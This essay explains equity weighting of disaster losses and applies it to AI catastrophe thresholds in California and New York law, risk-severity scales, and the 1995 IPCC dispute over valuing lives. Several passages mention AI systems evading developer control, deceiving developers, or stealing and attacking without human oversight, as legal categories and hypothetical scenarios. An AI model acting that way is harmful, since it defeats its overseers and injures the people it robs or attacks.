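# Equity weighting and the distribution of AI catastrophe losses across people and countries

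## What a loss total counts, and what a weight does to it

Equity weighting is a method from welfare economics for adding up gains and losses that fall on people with different incomes. The analyst multiplies each loss by an equity weight, which is larger when the people who bear the loss are poorer, and then sums the results. Most loss estimates are unweighted totals, in which a dollar of damage to a bank's head office counts the same as a dollar of damage to a market stall.

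Economists have argued over such weights for decades, mainly in connection with taxes, public investment and climate damage. Anyone estimating the cost of a catastrophe involving artificial intelligence faces the same choice. Examples include an AI-assisted cyberattack on payment systems in several countries, or an outbreak of a pathogen designed with an AI system's help. Such events could cause losses in rich and poor countries at once. Before asking whether to weight these losses, it helps to know what an ordinary loss total contains. The most developed methods for calculating one come from property insurance.

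### From a hazard to a curve

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that makes up for a thin historical record with a long list of hypothetical events. Insurers adopted such models widely after Hurricane Andrew, which bankrupted 11 of them in 1992. Clark, Manghnani and Chang (2025), in *IAA Risk Book Catastrophe Risk*, a handbook chapter for actuaries, describe four components:

- The event catalogue contains thousands of simulated storms, earthquakes or attacks, each with a location, a severity and a yearly rate of occurrence.
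- Intensity formulas give the wind speed or ground shaking at every site an event reaches.
- Damage functions turn that intensity into a ratio of repair cost to replacement value. Engineers call this ratio vulnerability. Social scientists use the same word for how badly people are placed to cope, which is a different thing.
- A financial module applies deductibles, limits and reinsurance terms, and so converts the physical loss into the part that insurers pay.

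The other input is the exposure, an inventory of the property at risk. For each building, the model multiplies the replacement value by the damage ratio, then adds the results across all buildings to get the loss for that event.

Event losses give two outputs, the average annual loss and the exceedance curve. An illustrative catalogue contains three floods, no two of which can happen in the same year. The small flood has a yearly probability of 10 percent and does $10 million of damage. The medium flood has a probability of 1 percent and does $200 million, and the large one has a probability of 0.4 percent and does $500 million. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives $1 million, $2 million and $2 million, so the average annual loss is $5 million, although no single year can produce that loss. The exceedance curve keeps losses of different sizes separate by showing the yearly chance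 of losing at least a given amount, which is 0.4 percent for $500 million, 1.4 percent for $200 million and 11.4 percent for $10 million.

Verisk, which sells catastrophe models to insurers, estimates in its *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) that insured property losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year worldwide. It estimates a 1 percent chance that a year's losses exceed $477 billion and a 0.4 percent chance that they exceed $606 billion. The industry calls these amounts the 100-year and 250-year losses.

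The event catalogue would be the hardest part of the model to build for AI catastrophes, which have even less history than terrorist attacks. Clark and colleagues report that there is little or no data on the likelihood of future terrorist attacks, so modellers rely on counterterrorism specialists. Losses from an AI catastrophe would still be added up in the same way.

### Where the bearer of the loss drops out

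The exposure inventory typically contains replacement values, construction type, occupancy, year built and location. The fields that Clark and colleagues describe do not include the owner's income, and the engineering does not need it, because a brick wall fails at the same ground acceleration whatever the owner earns.

The omission matters when the model adds up losses. Suppose a flood does damage worth 2 percent of replacement value in two districts of 1,000 houses each. In the rich district, households earn $50,000 a year and a house costs $500,000 to replace. In the poor one, they earn $2,000 and a house costs $20,000. The average household loses $10,000 in the rich district and $400 in the poor one, a fifth of a year's income in both cases. The model's total is $10.4 million, 96 percent of it from the rich district, so a planner who ranks districts by expected loss will build the flood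 wall there.

*Shared hazards, unequal outcomes*, a study of coastal flooding, criticises conventional risk models in general for measuring risk only by the value of assets. Choong, Giardino and colleagues add that analysts often report the results only in aggregate. *The importance of accounting for equity in disaster risk models* (2023) reviewed 69 risk assessments by major international development organisations and found that only about 28 percent attempted to quantify how impacts differ between groups, even though these organisations work on poverty.

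The financial module removes more people from the count. An earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025 caused roughly $12 billion of economic loss, of which, according to Verisk, insurers covered less than $100 million. An insured total therefore contains under 1 percent of that disaster. The same filter shapes the world figures: Asia accounts for $10 billion of the $171 billion insured average, about 6 percent, but for $71 billion of an economic average of some $450 billion, about 16 percent. (Verisk warns that the insured shares behind the economic figures are very uncertain.)

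Before the losses are summed, an analyst can still match each loss's postcode to income data, but nobody can recover the incomes from the total. When the analyst applies the weights matters especially for the exceedance curve. An analyst can weight each region's average annual loss and add up the results, but points on the curve can't be added this way because the regions rarely have their worst years together. Verisk's 100-year losses for its five regions sum to $694 billion, while its 100-year loss for the world is $477 billion. To produce a weighted curve, an analyst has to weight the losses inside each simulated event and then sort the events again, which may move a flood that ranked low in dollars well up the list.

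### Deriving the weight

The case for weighting starts from diminishing marginal utility, the assumption that an extra dollar does less for a person's well-being the more that person already has. Economists usually express it with the isoelastic utility function, which Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007), in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, use for carbon damages. A person who consumes c dollars a year has utility

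u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

where η (eta) sets how fast the value of a dollar falls. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm, u(c) = ln c, takes its place.

The weight takes three steps.

1. Differentiate. The slope of the utility function is c^(−η), also in the logarithmic case, where it is 1/c. This slope is marginal utility, the well-being that one more dollar brings.
2. Treat income y as consumption. A small loss of L dollars then lowers well-being by about L × y^(−η).
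3. Convert back into dollars. Pick a reference income and divide by marginal utility at that income. The result is L × (y / reference income)^(−η).

The multiplier on L is the equity weight:

w = (y / reference income)^(−η)

Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson, in *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, arrive at the same expression, with median income as the reference. With a reference income of $10,000, three illustrative incomes get these weights:

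| Annual income | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (high) | 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.04 |
| $10,000 (middle, the reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2,000 (low) | 5 | 9.5 | 25 |

The spread of incomes in the table is realistic. In the data Ferranna and colleagues use, average income per head, adjusted for price differences, is about $51,700 in high-income countries and $1,900 in low-income ones. A dollar lost at the bottom of the table counts 25 times as much as one lost at the top when η = 1, about 91 times as much when η = 1.4, and 625 times as much when η = 2. Published estimates of η for rich countries often lie between 1 and 2. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which sets British practice on discounting, uses 1.0.

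In the two flooded districts, setting η = 1 changes the rich district's loss from $10 million to $2 million and the poor district's from $0.4 million to $2 million. The weighted losses are equal because equal percentage losses count equally with logarithmic utility (η = 1), and every household in both districts lost a fifth of its income. At η = 2, the weighted losses are $0.4 million for the rich district and $10 million for the poor one, so the flood wall goes to the poor district. The decision can therefore depend on whether η is above or below 1.

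Setting η to zero makes every weight equal to one, which gives the unweighted total. As η grows without limit, only the worst-off person's loss matters. Anthoff and colleagues point out that η can describe either how quickly a person's own marginal utility falls or how much a society dislikes inequality, and that the two values logically need not be equal. How people save or insure themselves is evidence about personal utility, but it cannot settle the ethical question of how much a society should dislike inequality.

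Very low incomes produce very large weights, and some practitioners cap them. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland 2025) limits weights to between 0.2 and 5. Acland, who worked on a weighted analysis at the US Food and Drug Administration, concedes that these thresholds are arbitrary. He defends them partly on the ground that little is known about marginal utility outside the income range they cover, roughly $14,000 to $140,000 for an American household after taxes, transfers and an adjustment for household size. Applied to the table above, his caps would make the columns for η = 1.4 and η = 2 identical to the column for η = 1. For a catastrophe that crosses borders, a cap designed for one rich country would therefore remove most of the effect of choosing a different η.

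Using average incomes causes a subtler problem. Because the weight falls steeply at low incomes and slowly at high ones, the weight at a group's average income is lower than the average of its members' weights. In an illustrative region where half the people earn $2,000 and half earn $18,000, the average income is $10,000 and the weight at that average is 1 when η = 1. That weight is correct if people lose in proportion to their incomes. But if everyone loses the same number of dollars, the correct weight is the average of 5 and 0.56, or about 2.8. An analyst who has only national averages cannot tell these cases apart. In the carbon estimates of Anthoff and colleagues, adding up damages by nation instead of by large world region could more than double the weighted result.

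Because the weight is a slope, it is accurate only for losses that are small relative to income. It understates the harm when a disaster takes most of what a household has.

### Why the reference income cannot change a ranking

The choice of $10,000 as the reference is arbitrary. Suppose, for illustration, that η = 1 and that loss A costs people on $50,000 a total of $100 million, while loss B costs people on $2,000 a total of $10 million.

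| Reference income | Loss A, weighted | Loss B, weighted | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $4 million | $10 million | 2.5 |
| $10,000 | $20 million | $50 million | 2.5 |
| $50,000 | $100 million | $250 million | 2.5 |

Changing the reference income multiplies every weighted loss by the ratio of the new income to the old, raised to the power η. With η = 1, moving the reference from $10,000 to $50,000 multiplies every weighted loss by 5. Because the factor is the same for every loss, the order of the losses does not change. Anthoff and colleagues give a matching result for policy, that multiplying all costs and benefits by one positive constant does not change which policies pass a cost-benefit test.

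The size of a weighted total, however, depends on which region supplies the reference income. In the same paper, that choice changes the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide by two orders of magnitude. *Intragenerational Equity in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Shimberg, 2023), a Yale undergraduate thesis, reports estimates from $154 to $2,466 a ton using a single damage function with different reference regions. A weighted total is close to meaningless as an amount of money unless the reference income is stated.

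Comparing a weighted loss with an unweighted cost makes the result depend on the reference income. Suppose a programme to prevent loss B would cost $60 million, and people on $50,000 would pay for it. The programme fails if the reference is $10,000, because the weighted loss is then $50 million, and passes if the reference is $50,000, because the weighted loss is then $250 million. Weighting the cost too fixes this. The cost becomes $12 million with the $10,000 reference and stays at $60 million with the $50,000 reference, so the programme passes both times by the same ratio. Critics of weighting would add that giving the $60 million to the victims would help them more. Anthoff and colleagues recommend using the region that does the cost-benefit analysis as the reference, because its own costs then need no adjustment.

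### Four questions that weighting runs together

A disagreement about a weighted total may be about any of four things, and the formula for w determines only one of them.

Economists call the question of whose losses count **standing**. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, defines social value as the value a proposal brings to UK residents. An insured-loss model in effect gives standing to policyholders. Weights cannot correct for an exclusion, because excluded losses enter the total as zero and stay zero when multiplied by any weight. For a catastrophe that starts in one country and spreads to fifty, the decision about standing may change the total more than any plausible η.

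**How a death is valued.** Analysts convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, or VSL, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Richer people pay more, so an analyst can let the VSL rise with income or use one figure for everyone. Equity weights affect these two approaches differently. Suppose the VSL is 100 times annual income. It is then $5 million, $1 million and $200,000 at the three incomes above, and the weights at η = 1 bring all three to $1 million. If the analyst starts from a uniform $1 million and applies the same weights, a death at the low income counts 25 times as much as a death at the high one. Ferranna and colleagues tell analysts who begin with a uniform VSL to adjust it for income before applying weights. Shimberg's grid of VSL and weighting choices leaves the cell for a uniform VSL with equity weights blank.

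**The weight w measures how income changes the value of a dollar.** Some writers also give extra priority to the worse-off, beyond correcting for the fact that a dollar buys them more well-being. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, call the correction for diminishing marginal utility a "utility-weight" and keep "equity-weight" for this extra concern, whereas climate economists generally use "equity weight" for the correction itself. For the poorest fifth of people in a low-income country, measured against that country's own median, Ferranna and colleagues calculate a weight of 3.4 from income alone. With a moderate degree of extra priority, which in their method also takes account of short and unhealthy lives, the weight rises to 7.2 for the young. They regard the amount of extra priority as an ethical choice and leave it to policymakers.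 Hammitt (2026) is more sceptical of weighting in general, arguing that even the income part of the weight depends on judgement because nobody has an objective way to compare well-being between people.

Suppose two hazards each cause one expected death a year. One kills one person every year, and the other has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing 10,000 people at once. Their average annual losses are equal, and if the victims have similar incomes, so are their weighted losses. A person who would pay more to eliminate the 10,000-death event shows catastrophe aversion. A person who cares whether the risk falls on one city or is spread thinly over the whole world has a preference for risk equity. The formula for w includes only incomes, so it reflects neither attitude. The exceedance curve distinguishes the two hazards because it retains the size of each event, but it doesn't show how few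 people share the loss.

### Reserves and public choices

The unweighted total is the right number for judging whether an insurer can pay its claims, provided it covers only that insurer's policies, because claims are paid in dollars. If an insurer covers every house in the two flooded districts in full, it owes $10.4 million. The weighted total at η = 1 is $4 million, so an insurer that had set aside that amount would be $6.4 million short. Clark and colleagues explain that insurers base many of their prices on the average annual loss, while they and their regulators set capital requirements from the tail of the curve, using the 100-year and 250-year losses in the United States and the 200-year loss in Europe. These uses all concern the insurer's ability to pay.

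A finance ministry that will have to rebuild roads and hospitals needs the same kind of figure for its budget. But when it decides which disaster to prevent, it is choosing between people, and adding up dollars is one way of choosing, equivalent to setting η = 0. The HM Treasury manual includes distributional effects in its definition of social value, and Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* describes the 2026 edition as encouraging weighting more strongly where it is relevant. American practice has moved the other way. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised its guidance to let federal agencies apply weights, and set out how to calculate them. Viscusi's *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not* criticised the revision for moving policy analysis from efficiency towards redistribution. The Trump administration rescinded the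 revision in 2025.

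## How AI risk measures and laws add up harm today

California and New York both define AI catastrophe in law, and researchers and companies have built scales and models to judge how bad one would be. None of the measures described below applies an equity weight, but they differ in how they treat poor victims, mostly because of details such as what counts as property.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

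The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of "frontier models", meaning models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

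- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property"

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or an act such as murder, extortion or theft. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of company shares does not count.

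New York adopted the same wording after first writing its own definition. The New York State Senate's first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a complete rewrite. She signed the act in December 2025 with a substantial rewrite planned for 2026, largely to match California, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then repealed the first version and adopted California's thresholds, its three kinds of conduct and its exclusion for shares. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amendment Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 as the final version of the act, which takes effect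 on January 1, 2027.

The threshold in California's bill also changed. In an early Assembly committee analysis, it was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In a later Assembly analysis, the number of people had fallen to 50 and included serious injuries. Legislators in both states therefore halved the number of people and kept the dollar figure.

OpenAI has used a much higher threshold. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which guides its decisions about dangerous capabilities, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Economic damage is broader than property damage because it can include lost income.

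### A billion dollars at two incomes

Suppose an AI system acting without supervision steals $1,000 in savings from each of 1 million people, for a total of $1 billion. The second and third columns below show what that loss means at each income and what a loss of 2 percent of income would be instead.

| Annual income | $1,000 as a share of a year's income | Total if each of 1 million people loses 2 percent of income |
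|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2 percent | $1 billion |
| $10,000 | 10 percent | $200 million |
| $2,000 | 50 percent | $40 million |

If a theft takes 2 percent of annual income, about a week's pay, from each of a million people earning $50,000 a year, the total loss reaches the $1 billion legal threshold. The same percentage taken from a million people earning $2,000 a year comes to 4 percent of the threshold, and each of them would have to lose half a year's income for the total to reach it. Losses among smaller groups of poor people can hardly reach the threshold. Together, 100,000 people earning $2,000 make $200 million a year, so losing all of it would amount to a fifth of the threshold.

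The 25-to-1 weighting at η = 1 is too low here because it is accurate only for small losses, and the poor victim loses half a year's income. With logarithmic utility, the $1,000 loss lowers a poor victim's well-being about 34 times as much as a rich victim's.

The pattern is similar for physical property. At the house prices in the flood example, an attack would have to destroy 2,000 houses in the rich district to do $1 billion of damage, but 50,000 in the poor one. The definition also doesn't mention lost earnings. If an attack shuts down a mobile payment network for a month and market traders cannot work, they may lose a twelfth of their annual income while everything they own stays intact. A lawyer might argue that part of this loss counts as damage to intangible property, but the text is unclear on this point.

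The threshold for people has no such problem. Fifty-one serious injuries meet it whether they happen in a poor district or in San Francisco. An engineered pathogen would almost certainly meet it long before anyone had added up the property damage, so the victims' income makes little difference to whether the law covers that kind of catastrophe. The law can still miss thefts and cyberattacks that ruin poor people financially without injuring them.

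The duty to report incidents has the same gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. A single bodily injury is enough if the developer has lost control of the model. Property loss alone appears to qualify only if it results from a catastrophic risk, so the $1 billion threshold applies again. The $40 million theft would therefore probably go unreported, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. California's separate chapter on whistleblowers is broader in one respect, because it counts unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as an incident if it leads to any property loss.

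### Victims in other countries

Neither state's definition limits where the victims must be. New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's definition refers to "people" without qualification. On the plain wording, 51 deaths in Nairobi caused by a model from San Francisco would count, although a court could read a territorial limit into either law.

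Both laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If an American military operation abroad used a frontier model lawfully, the people it killed would fall outside the definition, however many there were. This exclusion makes standing depend on who caused the harm rather than where the victims live.

The laws' omission of location may matter more in practice than any exclusion. A developer has to publish its own thresholds and summarise its assessments, but neither law requires it to break down possible victims by country or income. A company could study attacks on American power grids and banks, find the risk acceptable, and never consider countries with weaker defences against the same attacks.

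### Pricing events that have not happened

Applying a legal threshold only requires deciding whether it has been met, but comparing or pricing risks requires an estimate of how much harm they could cause. For AI catastrophes, there is almost no historical data from which to make that estimate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using invented scenarios to fill the gap.

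Their model is an exercise from American terrorism insurance, in which insurers receive a detailed fictional attack and estimate what it would cost them. In one such exercise a car bomb scatters caesium-137 from a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind blowing to the northeast. Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a standing procedure for AI:

1. An agency, which can be a company, a non-profit or a government body, writes the story of a catastrophe, including the people and machines involved and what each of them does.
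2. Underwriters estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates into one expected loss.
5. It publishes the story and the numbers.
6. It writes a new story, and the procedure starts again.

Leaving aside slow, steady losses, which the exercise does not try to estimate, the result of step 4 is

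expected loss = λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined)

where λ (lambda) is how often a type of event happens and ξ (xi) is its average cost. For illustration, take an observed type of accident with a yearly rate of 0.1 and an average cost of $50 million, and an imagined attack with a yearly rate of 0.01 and a cost of $1 billion. They contribute $5 million and $10 million, so the expected loss is $15 million a year.

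Underwriters need location in step 2 to know which insured buildings lie downwind, but the formulas then leave it out. Each event enters them as a single non-negative loss, and the equations for frequency, average cost and variance contain no term for place or income. Underwriters could split each loss by income group so that the agency could weight it, but the Atlanta exercise asks for property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation claims, which leave out the losses of a street vendor with no insurance.

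The choice of scenarios could distort the total even more. Carpenter and colleagues compare their method with an analyst who relies on past events and notices an imagined catastrophe only with probability π. That analyst underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 0.2, the analyst misses $8 million of the $10 million in the example above. The paper uses this result to argue for writing more scenarios, but the same arithmetic applies to places that nobody writes about. Its two main scenarios are set in Atlanta and on the New York subway, where a terrorist exposes 5,000 riders to an AI-designed nerve agent. If no one writes a scenario set in Dhaka, Dhaka adds nothing to the estimated loss, whatever the weights. Carpenter and colleagues recommend working on several categories of risk in parallel, but they define those categories by type of event, such as grid failures and new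 pathogens, rather than by place.

This would matter most if a government acted on the total. The paper discusses "red line" events, whose expected cost is so high that a regulator would ban or delay the use of AI. If losses are counted in unweighted dollars, a scenario that ruins a poor region does little to raise the total to that level.

### Severity bands

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoided a single total. It asked experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at five levels of severity between 2025 and 2030, and each expert divided 100 points among the levels. The group defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

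| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

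(The dollar bands jump from $10 billion to $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level.)

The scale uses the same dollar thresholds for every country and income. The $1 billion theft from people on $50,000 is therefore severe and the $40 million theft from people on $2,000 is only substantial, although both take 2 percent of the victims' income. With η = 1 and a reference income of $10,000, each would have a weighted loss of $200 million, and both would be severe. The bands are so wide that weighting would often leave a loss at the same level, changing it only when the unweighted amount is close enough to a boundary.

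Two other features of the scale help poor victims without any weights. If an event causes several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reaches, so a disaster with many deaths and little financial loss takes its level from the deaths. The scale also measures infrastructure damage by the area affected, so the collapse of a whole country's infrastructure is severe whatever the repairs cost, whether the country is small and poor or large and rich. Unequal treatment of groups is listed as a separate kind of harm, ranging from "noticeable bias" to global oppression, but it doesn't affect how the scale counts dollars.

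When a measure sets one threshold for the number of people harmed and another for money lost, dividing the money threshold by the number of people gives a rough exchange rate between the two.

| Measure | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York's final version | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | About $20 million |
| New York's repealed version | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
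| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |
| MIT FutureTech, start of "severe" | 100 casualties | $100 million | $1 million |
| MIT FutureTech, start of "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion | About $100,000 |

These figures indicate which threshold an event is likely to cross first, though nobody proposed them as the value of a life and several of the thresholds include injuries. At $20 million per person, a deadly event will usually reach the state laws' casualty threshold before their damage threshold, and the casualty threshold counts a poor person's death as much as a rich person's. At the top of the MIT scale, by contrast, a $100 billion financial loss with no deaths gets the same level as a million deaths.

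### Sorting losses by insurance policy

CyberCube sells cyber risk models to insurers and has a commercial interest in persuading them that AI is a new risk in need of modelling. In 2026 it published six "event families" for AI. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, describe them as follows:

- legal claims that arise from a model's design, such as copyright and privacy cases
- bad output that a person then acts on
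- bad decisions that an AI system makes itself
- physical injury and damage
- AI-assisted attacks, such as deepfake fraud
- failures in the AI supply chain, such as an outage at a company whose model thousands of others use

Insurers can set the families against 11 types of policy in a grid and mark each square as covered, excluded or unclear. The framework gives no loss estimate for any family and doesn't use the victims' income or location in the sorting. It doesn't need this information because its purpose is to help an insurer find out which of its policies might have to pay.

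Using such a grid to measure harm to society would cause problems. The examples of physical harm include two deaths. One was in a 2019 car crash, after which a Florida jury awarded the victim's family $243 million against Tesla. The other was in Chakan, India, in 2021, when a factory robot fell on a worker. Laux and colleagues list no payment for that death. An insurer adding up claims would record the first death at the jury's figure and the second at whatever a policy in India paid, if there was one. The legal family includes a $1.5 billion settlement between authors and the AI company Anthropic over pirated books. That exceeds California's $1 billion threshold, but it doesn't count as a catastrophe under the state's law because no weapon, unsupervised crime or loss of control was involved.

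### What a weighted threshold would have to specify

Everyone reads "$1 billion" the same way, and that is a large part of the case for it. California's legislators clearly cared about clarity. From 2027 a state department must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, and it must consider whether a company can tell in advance that it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The harm thresholds are not among the definitions it has to review. (In New York, the office that runs the RAISE Act can recommend any change to the act in its annual reports from 2028.)

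A weighted threshold would do badly by those standards. With a reference income of $10,000, the $40 million theft from people with incomes of $2,000 counts as $200 million if η is 1 and as $1 billion if η is 2. A developer and a state attorney general could each choose a defensible η and disagree about whether the law applied. The legislature would have to fix η, the reference income and the income data in the statute, and the developer would still have to predict where the victims of a future attack will live.

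The choice of reference income alone could make equity weighting politically unacceptable. At η = 1 and a reference income of $10,000, a $1 billion loss among Californians earning $50,000 counts as only $200 million and falls below the law's threshold. Raising the reference to $50,000 keeps that loss at $1 billion, but the $40 million theft abroad then also counts as $1 billion.

There is also a good argument that using the flat number rarely leads to the wrong classification. Developers assess what a model could do before any harm occurs. If a model can shut down the payment system of a low-income country, it can probably do the same in a high-income one, so a developer who considers only the high-income country will still classify the model as dangerous. This argument holds for the most capable models but is weaker where the victims' poor defences make the attack possible. Laux and colleagues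 describe an attacker with little skill who used AI tools in early 2026 to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries. The attacker looked for weak passwords and did not exploit any flaw in the devices. A model that poses little threat to a large American bank might be able to empty the accounts of a small lender with poor security, and the total loss would be far below $1 billion.

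In California and New York, the threshold triggers duties to assess, publish and report. The penalties for neglecting those duties are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York, and none of the money goes to victims. A crude threshold is easier to accept for triggering these duties than for deciding which countries get help with their defences.

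Legislators who wanted to close the gap could keep the flat thresholds and add a third, such as 100,000 people each losing more than a tenth of a year's income. A regulator would need income data to apply it, but would not have to choose η or a reference income. The new threshold would cover the theft of $1,000 each from a million people who earn $2,000 a year, but not the theft of $40 each.

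## The 1995 dispute over the value of a death in rich and poor countries

A law can set separate thresholds for deaths and dollars, but a model that produces a single loss total has to convert deaths into dollars. When the victims live in countries with very different incomes, the conversion can determine the result. In a 1995 draft, economists advising the United Nations on climate change valued a death in a rich country at fifteen times a death in a poor one, and governments refused to approve the summary.

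### The values and where they came from

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. David Pearce, an economist at University College London, led the team that wrote a chapter on the "social costs" of warming for the IPCC's Second Assessment Report. The team relied mainly on estimates by two of its members, Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, and put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of world output a year.

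That damage included deaths. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reported that the economists valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer developing ones. Lean (1995), in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*, gave the same range in pounds. The economists valued lives in the former Soviet Union at about a fifth of the western figure.

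The gap arises because the VSL depends on what people can afford to pay for safety. The IPCC's 2001 report gives the example of a community of 100,000 people, each willing to pay $10 to cut the risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $1 million. If people in a poorer community would pay $2 each for the same reduction in risk, their VSL is $200,000.

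The number of deaths had a weaker basis than the price. According to Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, it came largely from a study of how a 4°C rise would affect the inhabitants of fifteen American cities, plus a series of extrapolations. (Aubrey Meyer ran the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group that campaigned against the chapter.)

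### Deadlock in Geneva

India objected first. Before the Berlin climate conference in spring 1995, its environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". A letter in the Global Commons Institute's files uses the same phrase and rejects the idea that the monetary value of people's lives differs around the world. In Britain, the government's environmental adviser, Crispin Tickell, told Lean that the figures were "ludicrous", and Meyer accused the economists of seeming to endorse "the economics of genocide".

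In late July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary at a meeting in Geneva. They wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one. David Pearce refused to revise the chapter, telling Fred Pearce that the dispute was "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". He said a common value might be legitimate, but the IPCC had not asked for one. He also said that averaging the values would barely change the chapter's conclusions, and that he saw no scientific basis for valuing every life at the rich-country level.

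Governments approved a reworded summary in Montreal in October. When a member of the British Parliament raised the differing values in December, the government answered that the summary already reflected reservations about them (Hansard, 1995). The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* does say there is "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" or how to add them up across countries, but it still puts total damage at a few percent of world output. It adds that valuing every life at a global average could leave the total unchanged while markedly raising the developing world's share, and that using the rich-country value would increase the total several times.

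To see how both results come about, suppose that a disaster kills 100 people who earn $50,000 a year and 900 who earn $2,000, and that the VSL is 100 times income.

| Value per death | Total | Share from the 900 poor victims |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million and $0.2 million, by income | $680 million | 26 percent |
| $0.68 million for everyone (the victims' average) | $680 million | 90 percent |
| $5 million for everyone | $5 billion | 90 percent |

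David Pearce was therefore right that an average value need not change the total. The total matters most when governments decide how much to spend on prevention. But the average value greatly changes the last column, which matters more when they decide where to spend the money.

The IPCC later moved towards the delegates' position. Its 2001 report, as summarised in IPCC (2007), recommended valuing deaths everywhere at a uniform figure based on average world income, "in order to treat all human beings as equal". Yet the 2007 report also put the global value of lives lost to climate change at $6 billion to $88 billion, citing Tol and Fankhauser's studies from the 1990s. Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?* (2007) describes a talk in which a co-chair of the IPCC's mitigation group gave the costs of cutting emissions but no figure for the damage avoided, and attributes the omission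 to the 1995 row in Geneva.

### What a common value did to the total

Meyer and Cooper did the calculation the delegates had asked for. They started with Fankhauser's estimate of $270 billion in damage a year and raised it to $485 billion to allow for faster warming. Then they changed one assumption at a time.

| Step | World damage a year | Share outside the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Fankhauser's damages with faster warming | $485 billion | 33 percent |
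| Every death valued at $1.5 million | $838 billion | 61 percent |
| Other damage also valued at rich-country rates | $1.5 trillion | 79 percent |
| Malaria, forced migration and malnutrition added | $11.2 trillion | 97 percent |

Valuing all deaths equally raised the world total by about 70 percent, less than the "several times" in the IPCC's summary. Most of the final figure comes from the last step, which includes 5 million extra deaths a year from malnutrition. Meyer and Cooper got that number by halving another study's forecast, which is a weak basis for the largest item in the table. Those deaths come to $7.5 trillion at $1.5 million each, but only $0.5 trillion at the $100,000 that the economists used for poorer countries.

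Giving every death the same value therefore changed the result only moderately with the chapter's own death count, but enormously with a prediction of mass deaths among the poor. The choice is likely to have a similarly large effect in a model of AI catastrophe, because an engineered outbreak could kill millions of people with low incomes while doing little damage to property.

Meyer and Cooper also objected that the economists had projected the low incomes of the time into the future. This objection is sound even if one rejects their totals. If an income of $2,000 grows by 3 percent a year for 55 years, it reaches about $10,200, and a VSL of 100 times income rises from $200,000 to just over $1 million.

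### Applying the weights after the valuation

Two years later, the economists Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997) gave their considered reply in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*. They kept values that depend on willingness to pay but proposed weighting them before adding them up across countries. On this view, if the distribution of income is unfair, the analyst should correct for it when adding up the damages, not when measuring them.

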